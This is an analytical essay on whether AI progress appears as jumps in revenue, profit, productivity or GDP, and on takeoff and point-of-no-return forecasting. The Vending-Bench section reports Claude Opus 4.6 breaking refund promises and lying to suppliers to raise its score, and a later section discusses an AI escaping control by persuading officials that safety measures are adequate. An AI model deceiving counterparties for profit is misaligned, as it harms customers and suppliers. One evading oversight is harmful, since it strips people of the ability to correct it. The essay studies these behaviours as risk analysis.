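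AI companies should be the easiest place for AI to raise productivity, because their staff know the tools and can reorganise their work around them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one of these companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research.

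This faster rate depends on the benchmarks more than it appears to, because it largely measures progress on a general index of benchmark scores. Researchers who raise those scores twice as fast with AI help aren't necessarily twice as productive at everything Anthropic does. Outsiders also can't examine the estimate closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

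### Models that run a business

A more direct test of whether a model can turn resources into profit is to give it some money and see how much it has at the end. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, does this with a simulated vending machine. In the original Vending-Bench (2025), the model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Its score is its cash plus the value of unsold goods.

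Each step is easy, but the model has to keep making sensible decisions for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But some of the model's runs went badly wrong. In one, it treated the business as closed and reported the daily fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a crime.

In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version in which the simulation lasts a year and suppliers may overcharge or go out of business. The table's profit column is the final balance minus the starting $500, divided by $500.

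| Model | Released | Average final balance | Profit per starting dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $1,999 | $3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $3,839 | $6.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | $15.00 |

The best balance rose quickly throughout, by roughly $700 to $1,000 a month, but without a jump and with little sign of a speed-up. It also had plenty of room to grow, since Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

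This score is defined much like the profit metric in AI Impacts' argument, which is an actor's profit over a year divided by the resources it started with. But the argument depends on a far larger starting sum than $500. A model that makes $15 from each dollar in one vending machine can't do the same with a billion dollars, because demand for snacks and drinks is limited. The simulated market also has no rivals using the same model to compete away the profit.

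Profit in the simulation can also rise without any benefit to customers. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised refunds and then didn't pay them, and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. A real business that did this would probably lose customers or end up in court. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how much AI models had improved at running an honest business.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea in the real world. In Project Vend, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude didn't take the offer.

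In a second phase later that year, the business mostly stopped losing money. This was partly because it ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic had also given the shopkeeper better records of stock and costs, and procedures that made it check prices before answering customers. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar machine into giving goods away, and it lost more than $1,000.

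### The revenue of AI companies

AI companies' revenue is a broader measure because it reflects what customers will pay for everything the models do. It grew much faster than most people expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

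But a wrong forecast doesn't prove a discontinuity, because the forecasters may have expected growth to slow. Revenue should instead be compared with its earlier trend. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, a twelvefold increase. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that revenue grew about tenfold in each of the previous years. At that rate, a twelvefold increase takes 13 months, so Anthropic was only about one month ahead of its trend.

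Anthropic's revenue growth surged to 144% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 47% in the third. These figures imply revenue of about $4.75 billion in the first quarter, and average growth of 84% a quarter over the two quarters before the surge. If growth had continued at 84%, third-quarter revenue would have been about $16 billion, close to the actual $17 billion. Revenue was about six weeks ahead of that trend in the second quarter, but lost most of that lead in the third.

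OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed slightly. Revenue rose by a factor of about 3.5, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was about $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

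Growth may have paused recently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue has not changed since September. Revenue that triples in a year should grow by about 20% in two months. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 now looks much too high, as he suspected it might be.

Revenue grew extraordinarily fast, but it did not jump and, on these figures, its growth did not speed up. Anthropic's sales grew about tenfold every year before Mythos became known, and they have roughly kept that pace since. A benchmark jump of a few months would be hard to see in revenue anyway, because a single good or bad quarter can put revenue several weeks ahead of or behind its trend.

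### Costs and profit

Profit didn't jump either. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blames computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity bought under long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, more than the whole loss. Excluding such charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of 15 cents per dollar of sales, down from 19 cents.

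OpenAI loses far more. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). But since sales grew by about half, the loss per dollar of sales fell from about $1.50 to $1.10. The company still expects its spending to exceed the cash it takes in by $45 billion in 2026 and by $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

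These losses fit AI Impacts' view that people who foresee a large payoff spend heavily to reach it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. That is roughly 13 years of sales at the third quarter's rate. Competition also shifts part of the gain to customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

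The losses are weaker evidence about the ability to make a profit, because an AI company's operating result combines the cost of serving today's customers with the cost of developing the next model. A company that stopped research might earn a great deal for a year, until its customers left for a rival's better model. That one year's profit, which the accounts don't show, is closer to what matters for AI Impacts' argument.

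The sharpest rise in AI profits came at Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips that AI companies use. Chips were the bottleneck, and Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion between the first and second quarters of its 2024 financial year, in the middle of 2023. Those sales had grown by about 51% a year over the previous five years, so the jump equalled about two years of growth at that rate. It equalled more than six years of growth at the much slower rate of the year just before it. Nvidia's net profit tripled in the same quarter.

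Even the larger estimate is below AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off, and one company's profit is not a broad metric. But an analyst who looked only at companies that build AI models would have missed the clearest case of a sudden rise in profit from AI.

### National output

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $108 billion, or roughly a third of a percent of US output. Their quarterly revenue was about $22 billion higher than a year earlier. Even if that whole increase were new US output, it would equal less than two months of national growth at 2% a year. A twelvefold increase in one company's sales may therefore hardly show up in national output.

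Revenue doesn't include what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and that gain could be much larger than the revenue. In a national survey in 2025, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that AI saved American workers about 1.6% of all working hours. They calculated that this could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Although productivity did not jump, it had grown by about 2.2% a year since then, compared with 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2019. But productivity varies a lot from year to year for other reasons, and saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more.

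*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used AI reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study found no measurable effect on their earnings or recorded hours. The records can't show whether they did more or better work in the same hours.

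Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ far more than the measurements do. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) assumes that over ten years AI will profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of output and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two, following Hulten's rule, gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade.

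The two forecasts measure slightly different things, but most of the gap between them comes from their assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each. Both predate the agents of 2026, and Acemoglu's assumption about the number of tasks now looks low. Even the Goldman Sachs figure would not count as a jump. Productivity growth would nearly double, so each year would bring just under two years of growth at the old rate.

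Todd expects AI to progress faster than most forecasters do, but agrees that AI had no large effect on output or employment by October 2026.

### Will adoption get faster?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will still depend on how fast people and organisations can change. Hospitals and courts can't change as fast as software. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs much sooner, while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want to find out whether regulators could safely make drug testing faster.

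This view goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the comparison sound unless a future discontinuity occurs, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Even then, he argues, nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

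The opposing view, which Besiroglu shares, is that an AI able to replace whole workers would spread faster than earlier tools, because a company could give it the same instructions, accounts and messages that it gives a new employee. Tom Davidson, who modelled the transition to advanced AI in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", the improvement of AI itself, from "impact takeoff", the growth of its effect on the world. The two can happen at different speeds.

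Davidson points out that impact can rise more suddenly than capability if more advanced AI spreads faster. Suppose that developers build an AI that can do a fifth of all office work in year 0, and one that can do all of it in year 6. If companies need ten years to adopt the first and five to adopt the second, the effects arrive in years 10 and 11. Six years of gradual technical progress then reach the economy in one. In general, if the two AIs arrive at times $T_1$ and $T_2$ and take $L_1$ and $L_2$ years to spread, the time between their effects is

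$$(T_2 - T_1) - (L_1 - L_2).$$

If the second AI took only three years to spread, its effects would arrive in year 9, before companies had finished adopting the first, and many would presumably skip the first one. A broad metric can therefore jump even though no narrow one has, as happened with the first transatlantic flight. This is consistent with AI Impacts' argument but doesn't follow from it.

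Davidson's model partly assumes that capability leads to use, because it counts AI as able to do a task only if companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Under that definition, Davidson's main forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it, though the forecast leaves out several possible delays in adoption. The model also includes physical bottlenecks, so even unlimited thinking by AI would only about quadruple world output if the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed and there was no new technology.

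Some of the evidence so far fits each view. Software companies have adopted AI agents within months, and a tenfold rise in sales every year is much faster than the spread of electricity. But the workers in Dillon's experiment saved time on email without changing anything that depended on their colleagues. Adoption may also look slow partly because AI can't yet do some of the work. If AI still fails at choosing research directions or finishing a client's project, a company would need to keep staff for that work however quickly it adopted AI.

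If organisations are the main obstacle to using AI, its use should keep rising slowly even after it can reliably finish whole projects. If unreliability was the obstacle, use should speed up soon after the models improve, first in work that people already do remotely and whose results customers can easily judge.

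## What can be concluded when no broad jump appears

Until AI use speeds up, forecasters have to judge whether jumps on AI benchmarks are important while revenue and national output look smooth. If important jumps always moved a broad metric, this smoothness would mean the benchmark jumps were unimportant at the time. If important jumps only usually move a broad metric, smoothness is weaker evidence that the benchmark jumps were unimportant, and we can calculate simply how much weaker.

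### How strong the inference is

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a narrow jump is important. If it isn't, there is still a 2% chance that the broad metric jumps for some other reason. Let $q$ be the share of important jumps that show up on the broad metric. By Bayes' rule, if no broad jump appears,

$$P(\text{important} \mid \text{no broad jump}) = \frac{0.3\,(1-q)}{0.3\,(1-q) + 0.7 \times 0.98}.$$

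When no broad jump appears, the chance that the jump is important falls from 30% to 8% if $q$ is 80%, but only to 23% if $q$ is 30%. Seeing a broad jump is much more informative, since it raises the chance to 94% if $q$ is 80% and to 87% if $q$ is 30%.

The right value of $q$ depends on the metric. National output stayed on or near its trend after the atomic bomb, the Atlantic telegraph and the railways, so even 30% seems too high for output. For a metric chosen in advance to match the technology's purpose, such as the gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool, 80% may be reasonable.

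Checking more metrics helps only if they would fail to jump for different reasons. With three independent metrics, each with a $q$ of 30%, seeing no jump on any of them lowers the chance that the advance is important to 14%. But slow adoption would keep profits, wages and output smooth together, so the second and third metrics would add almost nothing to the first.

The absence of a broad jump is weak evidence early on. If only 10% of important jumps show up in broad measures within a year, a smooth first year lowers the probability that a jump is important from 30% to 28%. Even a probability of 8% may be too high to dismiss when the possible effect is a catastrophe.

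### Rival explanations

A broad metric can stay smooth after a narrow jump for at least five reasons, and each predicts something else that a forecaster can look for.

| Why the broad metric stayed smooth | Historical example | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The gain was small | The Great Eastern | Users would give the technology up for little money |
| The gain is delayed | Electric power | Organisations that have finished adapting pull ahead of the rest |
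| The metric misses the gain | Cheaper artificial light | Physical measures improve while dollar figures don't |
| The rate of progress changed, not the level | The laser | Small departures from the old trend keep growing in the same direction |
| The gain lies outside the economy | The atomic bomb | Governments copy the technology, restrict it or prepare against it |

Direct evidence of this kind can easily outweigh a smooth broad metric. Suppose that 90% of important technologies, but only 10% of unimportant ones, are such that users would demand a lot of money to give them up. If surveyed users say they would demand a lot for this one, the 23% chance that it is important rises to 73%, and the 8% chance rises to 44%. These numbers are invented, but a survey takes much less time than waiting ten years for output figures.

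Delay is the hardest explanation to test, because it fits almost any early result. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring and so may at first lower output and employment. A useless technology that companies bought by mistake would also lower output, so a forecaster who attributes the missing jump to delay should say how long the delay will last and which organisations should benefit first.

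A change in rate can also take a long time to detect. Suppose output normally grows by 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a new technology raises average growth to 3%. If the years are independent, the new average takes about 16 years to stand two standard errors above the old one. By then output is about eight years ahead of its old trend, although no single year's growth was surprising. If average growth rose to 6% instead, one year would be enough.

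### How statisticians calculate real output

The broad metric may also miss a gain that has already happened. Real gross domestic product (GDP) is a country's total output after removing the effect of inflation. Moulton (2003) explains in *Working with Chain-type Aggregates* that inflation has no single rate to remove, because some prices rise while others fall. Statisticians therefore have to decide how much each product counts, and the prices they use for this can greatly change the real GDP figure.

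In *What do GDP growth curves really mean* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, all at $1 per unit. A much better way to make brass then cuts its price to 10 cents and raises production to 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, because each unit of brass is valued at a tenth of its old price.

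Wentworth infers that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection would each have cost a person in 1960 at least a hundred years' income, if anyone could have made them. Wentworth concludes that smooth real GDP is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth. Even after a massive jump in AI, statisticians would calculate output at post-jump prices, which would give most weight to whatever AI had not made cheaper.

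This conclusion is too strong for current US figures. Before 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles them, used the prices of a single base year. When it moved the base year forward, its estimates of past growth tended to shrink, as in the change from 200% to 36% in the brass example. The bureau now uses the method defined in its *Chain-type indexes*. For each pair of neighbouring years, it calculates growth at each year's prices, takes the geometric mean of the results, and links these yearly figures into a series. For Wentworth's economy this gives growth of $\sqrt{3 \times 1.364} - 1$, or about 102%.

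The table adds a version in which brass starts at 5% of spending instead of half.

| Prices used | Growth if brass starts at 50% of spending | Growth if brass starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 200% | 20% |
| New prices | 36% | 2% |
| Chained | 102% | 11% |

Even with the smaller share, chained output rises by more than five years' worth of growth at 2% a year. So if a widely bought product suddenly fell to a tenth of its price and people bought five times as much of it, US output would visibly jump. Wentworth mentions chaining and accepts that rapid growth in one industry can raise output for a few years, until its price has fallen too far. After that, further improvements add less and less to output because the product's share of spending shrinks. If brass starts at half of spending, for example, it makes up only a third after the discovery.

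Several readers of Wentworth's post argued that giving cheap goods a low weight is correct. Computers in 1960 planned space missions and ran banks, while many of today's extra transistors help people watch videos, so a million times as many transistors aren't worth a million times as much. One reader gave the example of wine made in 2058. Nobody can buy it at any price before then, so its price falls from infinity to something small that year, but hardly anyone would call this a technological revolution. Wentworth replied that he wasn't using output to measure how well off people are. He argued that a forecaster who wants to know how strange the future will look should ask how the present would look to people in the past, and that old prices are more informative for that purpose.

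Both sides can be right, because they want output to measure different things. The importance of a jump depends on how much the new technology is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Economists call this consumer surplus, and no version of real GDP is designed to measure it. Another reader imagines a pill that gives everyone thirty more years of health. If the pill starts out very expensive and gets cheaper, output rises a great deal. If it is very cheap from the first day, the benefit is larger and more sudden, but the pill adds little to output directly, and output might even fall because much of the health-care industry would go out of business.

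### The price of light and the profits of inventors

Official figures can miss improvements even in ordinary goods. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated what people paid for light itself since Babylonian times and compared this with a traditional price index for lighting. Since about 1800, the traditional index understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

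A price index usually tracks the prices of things people buy, such as candles, lamps and fuel. If a new lamp costs the same as the old one but gives ten times as much light, an index that compares the lamps' prices records no change. This error is therefore largest when a new technology replaces an old one, which is also when a forecaster would look for a jump.

The effect on total output is much smaller. A factor of 900 to 1,600 over roughly 190 years is an error of 3.6% to 4% a year. If people spend 1% of their income on light, correcting this error would add about 0.04 percentage points a year to the growth of total output. Nordhaus's result shows that the figures for one industry can miss an enormous improvement. The figures for national output would be badly wrong only if many other products had the same problem, which Nordhaus considers possible.

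Profit is a weak measure of technological jumps for a different reason, which is that innovators keep little of the benefit. Suppose an invention raises national output by 5%, equal to two and a half years of normal growth. If innovators at first keep 7% of that, as Nordhaus estimated, they gain 0.35% of output. If total profits are a tenth of output, they would rise by 3.5%, less than they often change from one year to the next. So the change in total profits might not look unusual even after an invention this large.

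That 7% is an average for businesses whose rivals can usually copy an idea. An owner of advanced AI with no close rival might keep a much larger share. A lack of any jump in profits is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden monopoly that sells its work than against a sudden benefit to everyone.

### Christiano's doubling test

Some forecasters look for faster growth in output instead of a jump in its level. AI's takeoff is the period in which it goes from having little effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018, Christiano proposed calling the takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years. If the test is met, the world will have changed drastically before the most powerful AI arrives, and people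 will have had some years to notice.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examines whether faster growth would be unprecedented. It looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in four times as many. It finds two apparent cases, both uncertain because estimates for such early dates are sparse. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it was a slow takeoff by this test.

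The test doesn't measure smoothness, however. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people in every kind of work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100%, and with some growth in human output, the total more than doubled. The test therefore counts this as slow. But even if human output stays constant, total growth in successive years is about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Three years before the doubling begins, a forecaster who looked only at total output would see growth of 7% and might think there was plenty of time.

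If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, just as steadily, the takeoff would count as fast. The one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, so AI would have added only 12.5% to total output before then. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs is roughly threefold growth a year. OpenAI's revenue has been growing at about that rate and Anthropic's at about tenfold, though neither company is likely to sustain its growth until AI does as much work as all of humanity.

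Total output can look ordinary until very late, even when AI progress has no jump and nobody is hiding anything. A forecaster who tracks AI output separately can see the change coming much earlier.

### A point of no return before faster growth

Kokotajlo objects to the doubling test for another reason. He argues that planning should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before or after world output speeds up, so output is a poor guide to how much time is left.

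Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from better AI, but they might depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI able to transform the economy arrives in year 0, and companies need five years to build the factories and products that use it. AI able to take control arrives in year 3 and needs six months to do so. The point of no return then comes a year and a half before the economic effects, even though the AI that caused it arrived three years later.

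Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might affect power sooner than output. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run costs as much as 3,650 workers paid $100,000 a year, so few companies would hire it in place of their staff. A political faction might still consider it a cheap adviser. An AI that wanted to escape human control might not have to win power openly if it could persuade officials that the existing safety measures were good enough, and some respected people would probably be telling them so already. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, in which case its abilities would never reach the market.

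One objection is that AI should have some economic effect before it causes a disaster, because there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster. Kokotajlo accepts that profitable uses will probably come first, but not that they will be big enough to speed up the whole economy, which he takes to mean growth of about 9% a year or more. Growth that fast might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, and by then it could probably cause at least one kind of point of no return.

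Christiano still expected output to speed up first. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then put each new system to work in the months or years before a much better one exists. The disagreement is about how long companies take to adopt a new system and how long it takes for a much better one to appear, both of which can be measured. If AI improves greatly every six months while most companies take two years to adopt a new system, most companies will be using AI that is about four generations behind. The evidence on adoption so far is too mixed to settle the disagreement.

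Kokotajlo claims that output is an unreliable guide to the point of no return, not that the point of no return must come first. This narrower claim seems right, because it requires only some of these possibilities to be realistic.

### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth really picked up around 1850. People elsewhere had therefore lost much of their influence over the future before they could have seen any warning in output figures.

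Some of the conquests were very quick. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztec Empire. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes how Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. Portugal was tiny, and Europe had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East. Disease greatly helped the Spanish in the Americas, but it didn't give the Portuguese the same help in the Indian Ocean.

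The precedent is weaker for Asia and Africa than for the Americas. Portugal held ports, but large states still ruled the land behind them. By common estimates, China and India still produced nearly half of world output in 1700. Britain took control of Bengal only in the mid-eighteenth century, and European states conquered most of inland Africa late in the nineteenth, with industrial weapons. European dominance might still have been preventable in 1700, even though it is easy to see coming in hindsight.

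World output may also be the wrong comparison. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700. Someone tracking the leading region's output would then have had some warning. Kokotajlo still thought most of the argument held, but agreed that the case was weaker evidence than before for a gap between output and the point of no return. The figures are also uncertain. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that the shape of long-run growth depends on the estimation method, and that a leading model probably overstates the role of innovation before modern times.

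Even if Kokotajlo is right about 1700, a warning from output figures may not have been very useful. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. In the faster case, the rise in output and the point of no return would come so close together that yearly figures could hardly separate them.

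A defender of AI Impacts' argument can reply that conquest did move a broad metric, just not an economic one. The number of people under Spanish rule must have risen far above its trend when Cortés won, and the share of the world's coastline or trade routes under European control probably also rose sharply. This is a good reply because AI Impacts' argument requires a jump in progress toward some broad goal that people were already pursuing, and rulers had been pursuing power for thousands of years.

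But this reply saves the argument by making it much less useful to forecasters. The number of people under Spanish rule jumped only once the Aztecs had already lost. A metric that moves only when the outcome can no longer be changed confirms that something important has happened but gives no warning. A measure of Spain's ability to conquer would have been more useful, but nobody could measure that until somebody tried. Recorded profit differs from the ability to make a profit in the same way.

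Power can also shift without a jump. Suppose one company or country controls 1% of the world's resources, and its resources double every year relative to everyone else's. Its share rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and then, in the seventh year, 56%. If its resources had been growing at this rate since its share was too small to notice, all of these figures would fit the trend. Grace considers a takeover of this kind less likely than one with a step change, which seems reasonable, since a steady rise gives rivals more time to respond. However, rivals respond only if they believe the trend will continue, and people often expect fast growth to slow down by itself.

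### What forecasters should watch

The most useful evidence comes from measuring abilities before anyone uses them. Unlike Cortés's opponents, AI developers and governments can test a system's skill at hacking, persuasion, deception or research under controlled conditions. They should test companies' internal systems as well as those on sale, because a company may have a much stronger model months before the public sees it. Revenue and output are poor measures of what AI can do if the strongest systems stay secret or go to only a few users.

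Market prices may move earlier than profits. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a much better guide than world output, since investors pay today for profits they expect later. A sudden rise in that value would be evidence of an important advance even if adoption was slow. If the value changed smoothly, that would be weaker evidence against an advance, because investors can't price in an advance they don't know about and have little reason to price in a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect the returns.

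Forecasters should track how widely AI is used separately from how good it is. If the best organisations gain a lot from a new model and others are gradually catching up, slow adoption probably explains why output has grown smoothly. If even the most enthusiastic users gain little after reorganising their work, the jump was probably small. Measures such as hours saved, working products delivered, or patients cured also help, because they don't depend on prices.

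For the risk of a takeover, the distribution of power matters more than its total. One company's share of the world's computing power could rise quickly while the total grew smoothly. Kokotajlo suggests judging a takeoff by the conditions just before a possible point of no return, including whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn, whether there are many different AI systems or only copies of one, whether several projects are at the front, and how worried people are. A reader of the essay proposed adding whether most influential people saw the new ability coming at least a year ahead. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they bear directly on whether people could still respond.

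A forecaster who thinks slow adoption is hiding an important jump might predict that early adopters will have at least 25% more output per worker than similar companies within two years. If the early adopters fall short, the forecaster should lower the estimate of the jump's importance instead of extending the deadline.
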